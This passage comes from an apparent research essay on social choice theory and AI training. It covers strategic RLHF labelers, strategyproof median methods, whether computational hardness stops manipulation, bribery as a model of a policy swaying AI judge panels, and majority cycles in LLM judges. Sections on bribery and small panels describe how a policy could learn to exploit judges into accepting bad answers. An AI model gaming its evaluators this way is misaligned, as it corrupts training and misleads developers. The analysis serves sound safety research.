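*Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) draws a closer connection between voting theory and reward hacking. It describes reward hacking as a failure of aggregation under "hidden context", meaning information about the raters that the training data leaves out. This reasonably describes some cases, since a rule that outputs one number discards the record of who objected and why. But this loss of information would occur even if every rater were honest.

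### Judges with a stake in the outcome

The theorem becomes relevant when evaluators care which model comes out of training, as human raters may. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) warns that labelers, the people who compare responses to produce training data, may be inattentive, strategic or ideologically motivated. A labeler who wants a chatbot to favour one side of a political dispute has the same kind of motive as a strategic voter. Clicking at random to finish sooner also harms the data, but it doesn't come from that kind of motive. Manyika, Wooldridge and Gan therefore treat effort and honesty as two separate parts of a labeler's strategy in *Mechanism Design for Alignment via Human Feedback*.

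An AI judge could also have a stake in the verdict, for example if it were itself in training and its reward depended on which response won. Whether language models would then vote strategically is still unclear. *Do Large Language Model Voters Strategize?* (Mousavi Davoudi, Gharagozlou and colleagues, 2026) presents a test with 600 small elections under five voting rules. The model receives a set of preferences and everyone else's ballots, and a program checks every ballot the model could cast to find out whether any misreport would get it a better result under those preferences. The paper includes the design and exact baselines, but no results for any language model. It also describes earlier experiments by Holliday, Kristoffersen and Pacuit, who trained more than 100,000 small neural networks to manipulate elections with limited information. The Borda count was comparatively easy for the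 networks to manipulate.

That finding matters because standard practice already uses a form of Borda count. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a reward model on labelers' comparisons and then optimizes a policy against it. Siththaranjan and colleagues showed that standard RLHF implicitly combines preferences by the Borda count, a result that *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) cites. A labeler can therefore try the trick from the table above and mark down a strong rival to the response they prefer.

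### How one labeler can steer training

Kleine Buening and colleagues give the most direct application of the theorem to AI training. In their model, k labelers each compare n pairs of responses. Each response has a list of numerical features, φ, and labeler i values it at θᵢ · φ, where the vector θᵢ contains the weight that labeler gives each feature. Labelers choose the response they value more with a probability that rises with the difference in value. The training method uses only these choices to produce a policy.

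A strategic labeler picks a false vector and answers as if it were true, in order to raise the final policy's value as measured by their real vector. A method is strategyproof if answering honestly is at least as good for each labeler as answering from any false vector, regardless of the other labelers' data. The developer aims for high social welfare, which is the average value of the policy to all labelers.

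Their simplest example has two labelers. If we call the features detail and caution, the first labeler values only detail and the second values only caution. Response a has ½ of each feature, and response b has ¾ detail and no caution. With honest data, a is worth ½ to each labeler, for a total of 1, and b is worth ¾ in total, so a method that maximizes average value chooses a. But suppose the first labeler pretends to dislike caution as much as they like detail. Then a appears to be worth nothing to the first labeler, its total drops to ½, and b wins. The first labeler gets ¾ instead of ½, and the second gets nothing.

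Taking the minimum instead of the average doesn't prevent this. Kleine Buening and colleagues also examine MaxMin-RLHF, which maximizes the value to the worst-off labeler. Suppose the second labeler values both features at ½. With honest data, the method picks a, which is worth ½ to both labelers, over b, which is worth only ⅜ to the second. After the same lie, a appears to be worth 0 to the first labeler, so its minimum falls below ⅜ and the method picks b.

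The damage can be much greater than in these examples when a labeler claims to value a feature that nobody cares about. Suppose ten honest labelers each get a value of almost exactly 1 from response a, while an eleventh gets 0 from a and 0.01 from b. Response b also has a lot of a third feature, which nobody values. If the eleventh labeler claims to value that feature with a strength of 10, b appears to be worth 9.9995 in total, against 9.999 for a. The method switches to b, and total welfare falls from about 10 to 0.01.

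This attack works only if one labeler claims a preference as strong as those of the other ten combined. Scaling every labeler's vector to the same length would block the attack, but it wouldn't fix the first example, where b would still beat a by 0.53 to 0.50 after the lie.

### The cost of making honesty optimal

Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that a better training method could remove labelers' incentive to lie, but only by accepting very poor results in the worst case. They turn any election into a training problem by making each option a response with its own feature. Each labeler values their first choice at 1, their second choice at slightly less than 1, and everything else at almost 0. If a training method is strategyproof, then so is the voting rule that elects whichever response the method selects. The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem then applies to that rule.

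If the rule has a dictator, the dictator might slightly prefer a₁ to a₂ while everybody else ranks a₂ first and a₁ last. The rule then picks a₁, for a total value of about 1, when a₂ would have given about k. If only two responses can ever win, everybody might rank both near the bottom, and the winner's total value is then close to zero.

Randomness doesn't help. Gibbard's result on lotteries shows that if a random rule never rewards labelers for misreporting their preferences, it must be a lottery over rules that each either depend on a single labeler or choose between two fixed options. Suppose every labeler has a different first choice but the same second choice, a compromise each values almost as much as their first. A rule that picks a labeler at random and follows their first choice never selects the compromise. A lottery that includes choices between fixed pairs might select it, but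 with enough possible compromises, there is always one it selects very rarely.

For every strategyproof method, there is some situation in which it achieves at most about 1/k of the best possible welfare, where k is the number of labelers. With five labelers, that is about 20%. This bound comes from extreme worst-case constructions, so it doesn't predict how much welfare a typical group of labelers would lose.

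### Medians and single-peaked preferences

Some voting theorists have hoped that profitable misreports would be too hard to compute. The classical way around the theorem is to drop its assumption that voters may hold any preferences. Preferences are *single-peaked* if the options lie on a line and each voter has a favourite point and likes options less the further they are from it in either direction. Preferences about room temperature are a typical example.

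Under this condition the median is strategyproof. Suppose three judges think a response deserves 4, 7 and 7, and each wants the panel's score to be as close as possible to their own. The mean is 6, and the first judge can pull it down to 4.67 by reporting 0. The median is 7 whatever the first judge reports, because the other two agree. If the others gave 6 and 7 instead, the median would be 6, and the first judge could only move it up, away from 4.

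*On strategy-proofness and single peakedness* (Moulin, 1980) shows that if each voter reports only their favourite point, every rule that is strategyproof and efficient and treats voters equally is a median of the voters' points and a smaller number of fixed extra votes. For three judges scoring from 0 to 10, two extra votes at 0 give the minimum of their scores, two at 10 give the maximum, and one at each end gives the ordinary median, but no choice of extra votes gives the mean.

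*New characterizations of strategy-proofness* connects these medians to "voting by issues", in which a group settles a series of yes-or-no questions. The median score is at least 7 exactly when most judges give at least 7, and the same is true of every other threshold. Each threshold is a vote between two options, a case the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem does not cover.

Quality scores meet the condition if judges care about the accuracy of each score and agree on what the scale means. A judge who cares which response wins is a harder case. Suppose two judges give response X a 4 and a 9 and both give response Y a 7, while the third judge's honest scores are 6 for X and 5 for Y. If the response with the higher median wins, Y wins by 7 to 6. But if the third judge reports 10 for X, X's median rises to 9 and X wins. This judge's preference about X's score, considered alone, is still single-peaked,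 with its peak at 10. The median gives the judge a reason to report that preference truthfully, but the reported score is then not an estimate of X's quality.

Choosing directly among responses requires a single ordering of them that suits every judge. Responses that differ only in length might have one, since each judge could have an ideal length. But if one judge likes the short response least, another the medium one, and a third the long one, no ordering works, because only the responses at the two ends of an ordering can be a judge's last choice. Judges can easily disagree in this way when responses differ in accuracy, tone and length.

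When the options vary along several dimensions, taking the median on each dimension remains strategyproof as long as each judge's preferences on one dimension don't depend on the other dimensions. A judge who wants more detail only when the answer is accurate doesn't meet this condition, and may get a preferred result by misreporting.

None of this matters for fixed AI judges, because they have no preference about the final score. A developer may still want the median for other reasons, such as its resistance to a captured judge, but the median gives the policy no incentive to satisfy every judge.

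### A median for labelers who may lie

Kleine Buening and colleagues use the same idea in an algorithm called Pessimistic Median of MLEs (maximum likelihood estimates). It finds the preference vector that best explains each labeler's answers and draws a region around it that probably contains the vector behind those answers. It then takes every combination of one vector from each region and computes the median of each feature separately. Finally, it chooses the policy whose value is highest under the least favourable of these medians. This pessimism guards against policies that look good only because of estimation error.

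To escape the 1/k bound, the algorithm needs the additional assumption that a policy can set the average level of each feature independently of the others, anywhere within a fixed range. The best policy then pushes each feature to one end of its range, depending only on whether the median weight for that feature is positive or negative. Training becomes a separate majority vote between "more" and "less" on each feature. A labeler who wants more detail but is outvoted can't change the result by claiming to want it ten times as much.

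If the algorithm knew the reported vectors exactly, honesty would always be optimal. But it has to estimate them, and an error can flip the sign of a median, so a small incentive to lie remains. The most a labeler can gain by lying shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of comparisons, so halving it takes four times as many. This maximum gain also depends on how well each labeler's comparisons cover all the policies that might result, including bad ones. RLHF guarantees usually require less coverage than this, but more is needed here because a lie could lead to any of those policies.

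Using a median instead of an average causes a welfare loss that falls roughly as √(d/k), where d is the number of features. Estimation error adds a loss that grows as k√(d/n). The algorithm's guarantee is therefore strongest with many labelers and even more data per labeler, and is weak for a panel of three. It also assumes that value is a linear function of known features.

The assumption of independent features is probably the hardest to satisfy. A medical answer can't list every side effect and also stay under fifty words. When features conflict like this, the panel can't decide on each one separately, and the proof of approximate strategyproofness no longer applies.

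### When ordinary RLHF is already strategyproof

In *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026) reach a more encouraging result in a related setting. They also assume linear preferences, but describe a deployed model by how often it picks each response when choosing between two. They prove that a method is strategyproof if it settles each of these choices by a vote in which extra support never hurts a response.

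Under some conditions, standard RLHF comes close to such a method. If training and deployment use the same mix of questions, the trained model affects every labeler's welfare in the same way as a procedure that picks a random labeler for each question and copies their answer. If labelers also always choose the response they value more, the procedure is strategyproof.

The apparent conflict with Kleine Buening and colleagues arises because the two papers study different methods. The methods that Kleine Buening and colleagues attack estimate how strongly each labeler feels and then add up or compare the strengths, so a labeler can gain by exaggerating. In the pooled method, a consistent labeler casts one vote per comparison and can't make it count for more. Each comparison is also between only two responses, whereas the proof of the 1/k bound relies on a policy that chooses among many.

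Wojtowicz and colleagues proved that a random dictatorship, because it ignores the strength of people's preferences, can lose an arbitrarily large share of the achievable welfare when a few people care intensely about something that most people mildly oppose. They also estimated preferences from real choices about kidney allocation, food donations, trolley problems and chatbot responses, the last from 2,387 annotators. The random dictatorship lost only a limited fraction of the achievable welfare in these four datasets, because none of them contained the extreme pattern used in the proof. For the chatbot responses, some annotators still ended up worse off than if the model had chosen between the responses at random.

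## Does computational difficulty protect a voting rule?

Voting rules that make honesty every voter's best choice can have serious drawbacks. *The Computational Difficulty of Manipulating an Election* (Bartholdi, Tovey and Trick, 1989) proposed a protection with fewer drawbacks. Voters may be able to manipulate a rule in principle, but if finding a misreport that helps them takes an impractical amount of computing, they might as well be honest. Later work found that the computing is usually easy, even for the rules that looked most promising. The idea offers still less protection to a panel of AI judges, because panels are small and a policy can learn what earns reward without working out how the votes combine.

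### Manipulation as a computing problem

Suppose a voter knows how everyone else has voted and wants to know whether any ballot would make their favourite candidate win. Under many rules, the voter can find out quickly by putting the favourite first, then filling each lower place with any remaining candidate who can take it without tying or overtaking the favourite. If no remaining candidate can take the next place, no ballot will work.

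In the earlier Borda example, the first two voters gave candidate a 4 points, b 6, c 2 and d none. The third voter wants a to win and puts it first, which brings it to 7. Putting b second would take it to 8, so c goes second. Putting b third would tie it with a at 7, so d goes third and b goes last. This is the same misreport that made candidate a win in the earlier table.

Bartholdi and colleagues proved that this method finds a winning ballot whenever one exists, if the rule elects the highest scorer and ranking a candidate higher never lowers that candidate's score. The Borda count meets these conditions, and so does plurality voting, in which each voter's first choice gets one vote.

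They turned to the theory of NP-hard problems to find a rule that resists such shortcuts. NP is the class of yes-or-no problems for which a computer can quickly check a proposed solution. "Quickly" means that the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. A problem is *NP-hard* if a quick method for solving it would yield a quick method for every problem in NP. Nobody has found such a method or proved that none exists.

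Bartholdi and colleagues' example of a rule that is NP-hard to manipulate comes from chess tournaments. Each candidate scores a point for every rival it beats in a head-to-head majority vote. Ties on points go to the candidate whose beaten rivals have the highest total score. Moving a favourite up the ballot can backfire, because any candidate who beat the favourite gets credit for beating a stronger opponent. For the proof, they constructed elections in which the manipulator's ballot settles a series of tied contests. Each contest stands for a true-or-false variable in a logic puzzle, and the manipulator's candidate wins only if the resulting values solve the puzzle.

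A better-known example is the single transferable vote (STV), which Australia uses for its House of Representatives. Each voter ranks the candidates. If nobody has a majority of first choices, the rule eliminates the candidate with the fewest and transfers each of that candidate's ballots to the voter's next choice among the remaining candidates. This repeats until one candidate has a majority.

Suppose 17 voters rank three candidates:

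| Voters | Honest ranking |
|---|---|
| 8 | a, b, c |
| 5 | b, a, c |
| 4 | c, b, a |

If the first count is 8 for a, 5 for b and 4 for c, then c is eliminated, its ballots pass to b, and b beats a by 9 to 8. If two of a's supporters falsely rank c first and a second, the first count is 6 for a, 5 for b and 6 for c. Then b is eliminated, its ballots pass to a, and a beats c by 11 to 6. With many candidates, a manipulator may have to keep several weak ones in the race for just long enough, and each changed elimination affects all the later ones. Bartholdi and James Orlin proved in 1991 that finding a successful manipulation is NP-hard even for a single voter, if the number of candidates can grow without limit.

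Bartholdi and colleagues acknowledged the limits of such proofs. NP-hardness means only that some elections are hard to manipulate, and those could be very rare. They compared the problem to cryptography, where a code should be dependably hard to break, not just hard in the worst case, and said that a proof of dependable hardness seemed out of reach. Shortcuts might also work well on real elections. If there are only a few candidates, a voter can try every possible ballot under any rule.

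### Hard elections are rare

Walsh (2010), in *An Empirical Study of the Manipulability of Single Transferable Voting*, tested how hard STV is to manipulate in practice. A program searched for a ballot that would make a randomly chosen candidate win, or proved that there was none. With 16 candidates and 16 voters who voted at random, it needed about 13 search steps on average, although 16 candidates allow about 21 trillion rankings. With 128 of each, it averaged 177 seconds on a desktop computer, compared with nearly two hours for an older algorithm.

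When Walsh held the number of voters fixed and increased the number of candidates, m, the search effort grew roughly as 1.008ᵐ. The older algorithm's worst-case bound is proportional to 1.62ᵐ. At 128 candidates, 1.008ᵐ is about 3 and 1.62ᵐ is more than 10²⁶.

Random ballots may not represent real ones, so Walsh also tried correlated ballots and samples from two real votes. In one, ten teams of scientists ranked 32 possible trajectories for NASA's Mariner spacecraft. The other came from a faculty hiring committee at the University of California, Irvine. Both resemble an AI panel more than a national election does, because they had a few expert evaluators and a fairly long list of options. The program again needed little computation to find a manipulation or prove there was none.

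Although the answer could be found quickly, a single voter could rarely change the result unless there were few voters and few candidates. So Walsh also tested coalitions whose members all cast the same ballot. A coalition about as large as the square root of the number of other voters could get a randomly chosen candidate elected roughly half the time. Against 100 honest voters, that means a coalition of about ten.

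Some elections are hard to manipulate. In *Where are the really hard manipulation problems?*, Walsh (2009) studied the veto rule, under which each voter votes against one candidate and the candidate with the least weight against it wins. Suppose there are three candidates, and a coalition of voters with different weights wants C to win. It has to divide its vetoes between A and B. If all the other voters have vetoed C and the coalition has exactly twice their total weight, the coalition must split its weight into exactly equal halves for C to win. Finding such a split can be very hard when the coalition is large and the weights are long numbers. But the problem became easy when one of the other voters, with a weight similar to those in the coalition, vetoed a candidate at random instead.

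Across both sets of experiments, almost every one of many millions of elections was easy to manipulate or to prove safe, as Walsh (2010) reports in *Is Computational Complexity a Barrier to Manipulation?*

Limited information may protect a voting rule better than computational difficulty does. Bartholdi and colleagues assumed that the manipulator knows every other ballot, because a rule that is safe under that assumption is also safe when voters know less. Holliday, Kristoffersen and Pacuit (2024) relaxed this assumption in *Learning to Manipulate Under Limited Information*, which reports the neural-network experiments mentioned earlier. Their elections had 5 to 21 voters and 3 to 6 candidates, and the networks received one of six kinds of partial information about the other votes. Under instant runoff, which is STV with a single winner, an ideal manipulator with full information could profit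 considerably, but the networks mostly could not. Computing can't have been the obstacle, since six candidates allow only 720 rankings. Minimax and Split Cycle were the least manipulable of the eight methods overall. Both always elect a candidate who beats every other one head to head, if there is one.

### Why the square root matters

The square root in Walsh's results comes from the typical gap in points between evenly matched candidates. Procaccia and Rosenschein (2007), in *Average-Case Tractability of Manipulation in Voting via the Fraction of Manipulators*, analyse rules that give a fixed number of points for each place on a ballot, such as the Borda count. If N honest voters vote independently, the gap between two such candidates is a sum of N random differences, which is typically proportional to √N. Each manipulator can change the gap by only a fixed number of points, so a coalition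 much smaller than √N can almost never change the result when N is large.

If the honest ballots all come from the same distribution, the power of a coalition much larger than √N but still a small fraction of all voters depends on the candidates' expected scores. If several candidates share the highest expected score, the coalition can almost always decide which of them wins. If one candidate has a higher expected score than all the others, its lead grows in proportion to N, and the coalition can almost never stop it from winning. In a large election, then, a manipulator can usually tell what is possible from the coalition's size and the expected scores, without any search.

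*Generalized scoring rules and the frequency of coalitional manipulability* (Xia and Conitzer, 2008) extends the threshold to a much broader class of rules that includes nearly every common voting rule, including STV. If the number of manipulators grows as nᵖ, where n is the number of voters and p is less than ½, the probability that they can change the result shrinks at least as fast as n^(p−½). If p is between ½ and 1, then under further assumptions, which hold for uniformly random votes, the probability that they can elect any candidate they like quickly approaches 1.

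That left coalitions of about √n voters as a possible source of hard cases. In many hard computing problems, the hardest cases occur where the probability of a solution jumps from 0 to 1. Mossel, Procaccia and Rácz proved in *A Smooth Transition from Powerlessness to Absolute Power* (2013) that there is no such jump here. The probability that a coalition of c√n voters succeeds rises smoothly with c, as it had in Walsh's experiments. This makes it less likely that the remaining cases are hard, though it doesn't prove that they are easy.

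We can learn little about a panel of five judges from these theorems. The square root of five is about 2.2, so a coalition of that size is nearly half the panel. The theorems also assume independent votes, which may be unrealistic for judges built from similar language models.

### How often a random lie works

The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem shows only that some profitable misreport exists, possibly in a situation that almost never arises. In *A Quantitative Version of the Gibbard-Satterthwaite Theorem for Three Alternatives*, Friedgut, Kalai and colleagues (2011) calculated a lower bound on how often a voter could profit without any planning. Suppose every voter ranks three options at random, and one voter replaces an honest ballot with another random one. The probability that this helps the voter, summed over all voters, is at least Cε⁶, where C is a positive constant and ε is the smallest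 share of outcomes that would have to change to turn the rule into a dictatorship or leave it with only two possible winners. For a rule that treats all options alike, the sum is at least C′ε², where C′ is another positive constant.

If ε is fixed, at least one voter's probability of success therefore falls no faster than 1/n as the number of voters, n, grows. That voter could find a lie that improves the result for them by trying random ballots, without understanding the voting rule.

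*The Geometry of Manipulation* (Isaksson, Kindler and Mossel, 2009) extended the result to four or more options under rules that treat the options alike. It showed that with n voters and q options, some voter can gain by misreporting in at least a fraction 10⁻⁴ε²n⁻³q⁻³⁰ of all possible sets of ballots, where ε is now the rule's distance from a dictatorship. *A quantitative Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem without neutrality* (Mossel and Rácz, 2011) extended the result to rules that don't treat the options alike.

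The bound matters because it shrinks only as a fixed power of the number of voters, n, and the number of options, q, so no rule can make opportunities for manipulation exponentially rare unless it is close to a dictatorship. The bound is useless as a forecast for a small panel, however. With five voters and four options, the minimum share it guarantees is below 10⁻²⁴, while actual opportunities are probably far more common.

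Friedgut and colleagues also explain why these results don't rule out the original proposal. Real votes are not uniformly random, and perhaps only a few voters can find a lie that helps them. The evidence against relying on computational difficulty is therefore strong for the rules and elections that researchers have tested, but it doesn't prove that every rule is easy to manipulate.

### Bribery is closer to what a policy does

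In all of these results, the dishonest voters are fixed in advance. In the bribery problem, an outsider chooses whose votes to change. Faliszewski and colleagues ask whether the outsider can make a chosen candidate win by changing at most k ballots. The outsider's position is closer to that of a policy, which has no vote but can try to influence whichever judges are most useful.

Bribery is computationally easy under plurality voting. The briber takes one vote from whoever is currently in the lead, gives it to the chosen candidate, and repeats until that candidate wins. Suppose nine judges each name the best of three responses, and X gets five votes, Y three and Z one. The briber must change at least three votes for Z to win. Moving two from X to Z produces a three-way tie, and moving one more from either X or Y gives Z the win.

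If some votes count for more than others, the briber has to choose more carefully which voters to bribe. In one published example, candidate a has two voters of weight 4, b has one of weight 5, and the briber's candidate has one of weight 2. Bribing the heaviest voter fails, because a still leads by 8 to 7. Bribing one of a's voters succeeds, because the briber's candidate then has 6, b has 5 and a has 4. A quick method still exists for this version, and for the version in which votes are equal but voters have different prices.

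The bribery problem becomes NP-hard, even for two candidates, when voters have both weights and prices. This version most resembles a weighted panel whose judges differ in how hard they are to fool. The briber has to find a set of voters with enough combined weight at a total price within the budget, and with many voters there are far too many sets to check one by one. But the hardness depends on very large numbers, and Faliszewski and colleagues give a quick method for cases where either the weights or the prices are small whole numbers.

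In approval voting, each voter approves any number of candidates, and the one with the most approvals wins. Bribery is computationally hard under this rule even when voters have no weights or prices. This is surprising, since manipulation by a fixed group is trivial: the members approve their favourite and nobody else. A briber also has to choose which voters' approvals to take away from the rivals.

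Suppose the briber's candidate trails each of six rivals by three approvals, and the briber can change two ballots. The briber makes both ballots approve only that candidate, who gains two approvals. To tie with every rival, the candidate also needs each of them to lose at least one approval. If the available voters each approve three rivals, the briber must find two voters who together approve all six. Checking every pair is quick, but with hundreds of rivals and correspondingly more bribes, this becomes a covering problem that nobody knows how to solve quickly.

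The difficulty disappears if the briber pays for each change to an approval separately instead of replacing whole ballots. The briber can then buy approvals for the favourite and remove approvals from the rivals as two separate tasks. Faliszewski and colleagues show that there is again a quick method, unless the problem combines large weights with large prices.

This easier version is a better model of training. A policy can change a response to win a judge's approval for it, but that doesn't change the judge's verdicts on other responses if the judge scores each one separately. When the reward is a majority of pass-or-fail verdicts, there are no rival responses whose approval could be lowered.

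### Small panels and approximate search

An AI panel is usually too small for any of this to be hard to compute. The table compares the number of possibilities in some typical searches with the number of rankings in Walsh's largest elections.

| What the search covers | Number of possibilities |
|---|---|
| Sets of judges to win over, out of 5 | 32 |
| Sets of judges to win over, out of 9 | 512 |
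| One judge's possible rankings of 8 responses | 40,320 |
| One voter's possible rankings of 128 candidates | about 4 × 10²¹⁵ |

With nine judges, a computer can check all 512 possible sets of judges almost instantly, whatever weight each judge has and however hard each one is to sway. Many panels also have only two outcomes, pass or fail, so there is no complicated ballot to design. The hardness proof for STV assumes that the number of candidates can grow without limit, while a training group contains perhaps eight or sixteen responses.

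Even if a panel were large enough to make the exact problem hard, that difficulty would not protect it from reinforcement learning. NP-hardness is an obstacle to a method that must give the right answer in every case. A policy only has to find responses that raise its reward, even if they satisfy a set of judges that is harder to satisfy than necessary. If some responses in a GRPO group happen to satisfy judges 1 and 3, and that is enough for a majority, training reinforces them. This works even if the policy has no information about how many judges there are or which ones decided the result.

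A policy also gets many more attempts than a voter. In experiments by Holliday and colleagues, limited information protected some voting rules from manipulation, even by networks that had trained on many elections. A policy also has limited information, since it receives only a combined reward, but it can try thousands of responses on the same judges and learn a little from each reward about what they accept.

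The harder part for a policy is finding a response that wins undeserved approval. The bribery theorems leave out this step, because they assume that every voter has a known price and, once paid, votes as instructed. A policy has to discover some wording or trick that makes a judge accept a bad answer, and it doesn't know in advance whether one exists. With a single judge, the voting rule poses no computational problem, since one verdict decides the outcome. Yet in Wang's experiments, described earlier, a small judge ended up accepting far more wrong answers than a larger one, although the theorems would treat the two cases as identical.

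Choosing a voting rule whose results are difficult to predict, in order to make exploitation harder, could also make good behaviour harder to learn, because a policy learns both from the same reward. In the second election of the STV example, a won by 11 to 6. If the two voters who ranked c first and a second were sincere, and response a then improved enough for both to rank it first, c would be eliminated first and b would win by 9 to 8. A reward based on this rule would penalize the improvement. Rules that are easy to compute and respond predictably to better answers are probably more useful for training, even though they also make it easier to learn which judges matter.

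Easy computation helps the developer too. Mossel and colleagues point out that an efficient way to calculate an election's margin of victory would be useful for checking results afterward. The margin is the smallest number of votes that would have to change to alter the result, and it is easy to calculate for a panel of judges. With three judges, a two-to-one pass has a margin of one and a unanimous pass has a margin of two. A developer could send the narrow passes to a human expert, who would catch some of the bad responses that fooled only two judges but would not see those that fooled all three.

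## Can a policy win every majority vote and still get worse?

It can, if each new response only has to beat the one before it. Suppose three judges score responses from 0 to 10, and a new response replaces the current one whenever at least two judges score it higher.

| Response | Judge 1 | Judge 2 | Judge 3 | Total | Judges who prefer it to the previous response |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 4 | 4 | 4 | 12 | |
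| Q | 5 | 5 | 1 | 11 | 1 and 2 |
| R | 6 | 0 | 3 | 9 | 1 and 3 |
| S | 0 | 2 | 5 | 7 | 2 and 3 |
| T | 1 | 3 | 0 | 4 | 1 and 2 |

Every new response wins by two votes to one, yet all three judges score T lower than P. A majority vote doesn't measure how much each judge's score changes, and at every step the outvoted judge's score falls by more than the other two rise combined. Comparing mean scores would have rejected all four steps. The decline is possible because the vote compares responses in pairs. If a rule instead gives each response its own score and accepts only higher-scoring responses, the last response can't score lower than the first by that rule.

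All three judges would vote to go back from T to P, which completes a *majority cycle*, a loop in which each response loses to the next. Each judge's preferences are consistent, and the cycle appears only when their votes are combined. *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (2025) proves that a set of three or more responses must contain a cycle if none of them beats all the others. If every response loses to another, we can keep moving from each response to one that beats it, and because the set is finite, we eventually return to a response we have already visited.

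### One dimension is safe, but several usually are not

Suppose three judges disagree only about length. Their ideals are 100, 200 and 500 words, and each prefers whichever response is closer to their own ideal. A 200-word response beats any longer one with the votes of the first two judges, and any shorter one with the votes of the last two. This is the *median voter theorem*, which Duncan Black derived in 1948. It also rules out cycles here. In a vote between any two lengths, the majority always sides with the middle judge, so each win brings the response closer to 200 words. (The strategyproof medians described earlier rely on the same kind of ordering.)

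Now suppose the judges also disagree about how formal a response should be, and their three ideals form a triangle on a plane. Unless a response lies on the line between two judges' ideals, some other response is closer to both and beats it. No point lies on all three sides of a triangle, so every response loses to some other response.

Suppose voters prefer options closer to their own ideal point, any point in the space is available, and every option loses a majority vote to some other option. Richard McKelvey proved in 1976 that a series of majority wins then leads from any option to any other, including one that every voter considers terrible. Norman Schofield extended the result in 1978 to other preferences that vary smoothly across the space, and it is now known as the McKelvey–Schofield chaos theorem.

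When responses vary in several dimensions, one can still be unbeaten, but this usually requires an unlikely symmetry among the judges' ideals. If the number of judges is odd and their ideals all differ, one ideal must lie at the centre, with the others in pairs on opposite sides of it. Almost any small change in a judge's taste breaks this arrangement.

A limited score scale can also end the chain. If the policy finds a response that two of the three judges give the maximum score of 10, no rival can get a higher score from two judges. That response may still be bad, because the policy may have earned both 10s by exploiting the judges.

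### Would a learner follow the path?

The theorem shows only that a path exists, so a learner may not take it. In politics, the worry is that a chair who controls the agenda will choose each proposal to reach a planned outcome, whereas a policy in training has no such plan.

The descent is only one possible path through the five responses above. From R, the policy could move to either P or S, since both would win the next vote. From S, it could move to P, Q or T. If the policy always moves to a randomly chosen winner, it has a one in six chance of going straight down from P to T. In the long run, it would spend only 5% of its time on T, but its average total would be about 9.7, well below the 12 it started with. Mediocre responses are therefore a more likely result than the worst one.

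These five responses were also chosen to contain a cycle. If each change instead raised or lowered each judge's score by one point, at random and with equal probability, the changes that won a majority would raise the total by 1.5 points on average. For the total to fall while the policy keeps winning votes, some changes must lower one judge's score by more than they raise the other two combined. Such changes probably become common only after the policy has used up the improvements that raise all three scores.

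How the votes enter training also matters. Developers often reduce several people's labels to a majority verdict on each pair of responses, then fit a reward model to those verdicts. As Halpern and Micha explain, this amounts to the *Copeland rule*, which ranks responses by how many majority contests they win. In our example, P and Q win three each, R wins two, and S and T win one each. A policy trained on that fixed ranking would settle on P or Q.

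The chain requires new comparisons as the policy changes. Iterative versions of direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a policy directly on pairs of preferred and rejected responses, provide them. In each round, the latest policy writes new responses, the evaluators compare them, and training on those comparisons produces the policy for the next round.

### How often do AI judges' preferences cycle?

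A single judge can also contradict itself when it compares responses two at a time. *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Xu, Ruis and colleagues, 2025) looked for cases in which a judge preferred A to B and B to C but not A to C. GPT-4-Turbo did this on 4% to 8% of instructions, depending on which three models' answers it compared, and GPT-3.5-Turbo did it on 21% to 23%. A judge that tossed a coin for every pair would produce a cycle like this 25% of the time, so GPT-3.5-Turbo was hardly more consistent than chance.

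Position bias, in which the order of the two answers affects the verdict, was part of the cause. But GPT-4-Turbo still gave contradictory verdicts on some instructions where the order made no difference. Contradictions were most frequent when the three models were of similar quality, which is a concern for training because successive versions of a policy are usually similar in quality too.

Other measurements vary widely. *LFQA-HP-1M* (2026), a dataset of preferences between long answers, reports cycles in 4.7% of cases for GPT-4o, 12.2% for Llama-4 and 15.3% for Gemini-2.5. *Diagnosing LLM Judge Reliability* (2026) found rates of only 0.8% to 4.1% across four judges of summaries, but the cycles were concentrated in a few documents, so a judge with a low average can still be quite unreliable on some prompts.

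*Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (2025) found that asking a judge to reason step by step made its pairwise verdicts more accurate but less transitive. Having a judge score each response separately removes that judge's cycles, since numbers can always be put in order. But the panel can still have cycles if it takes a majority vote on each pair, as the first table shows.

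These rates are all for single judges. If three consistent judges each ranked three responses at random, their majority preferences would form a cycle one time in 18, or 5.6% of the time. Judges who mostly agree would produce fewer cycles.

Cycles on individual prompts may also cancel out across many prompts. Xu and colleagues compared 20 models with one another and found no outright cycle among them when they averaged GPT-4-Turbo's verdicts over all instructions and both answer orders.

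### Training as a game

Even if every response loses to some other, training can aim for a policy that no other policy beats more than half the time. Munos, Valko and colleagues (2023) propose this goal in *Nash Learning from Human Feedback*. They treat training as a game between two policies, each trying to produce the response that evaluators prefer, and seek a Nash equilibrium of that game. Unlike a reward model, this approach can represent cycles in evaluators' preferences.

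*Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues, 2025) shows that the solution of this game is a known voting rule called a *maximal lottery*. The rule picks the winner at random, with probabilities chosen so that no alternative is preferred to the lottery on average. If one response beats all the others, it gets a probability of 1, but in a cycle several responses share the probability.

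For the five responses above, the maximal lottery picks P, Q and R with probability one third each and never picks S or T, the bottom of the chain. But the policy would still give R a third of the time, even though the second judge scored it 0, and the average total would be 10.7, compared with 12 for P.

Maura-Rivero and colleagues tested the idea on a small language model, Gemma 2 2B, with simulated voters whose preferences among red, green and blue formed a cycle. A policy trained by self-play, in which its own responses compete with one another, ended up naming each colour about a third of the time instead of continually switching to whichever colour had won most recently. A policy trained on a reward model always named green, an arbitrary choice.

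That outcome is not guaranteed. For many self-play methods, theory shows only that the average of all the policies produced during training approaches the equilibrium, while the latest policy may keep circling around it. *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* (2026), which lets the preference model change during training, proves a result of this kind. *Extragradient Preference Optimization (EGPO)* (2025) points out that using the average would mean storing and running every past model, so it aims to make the final policy converge instead. *Proximal Point Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) found a possible instability in simple self-play and modified the updates to make them more stable.

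### Has anyone measured cycling?

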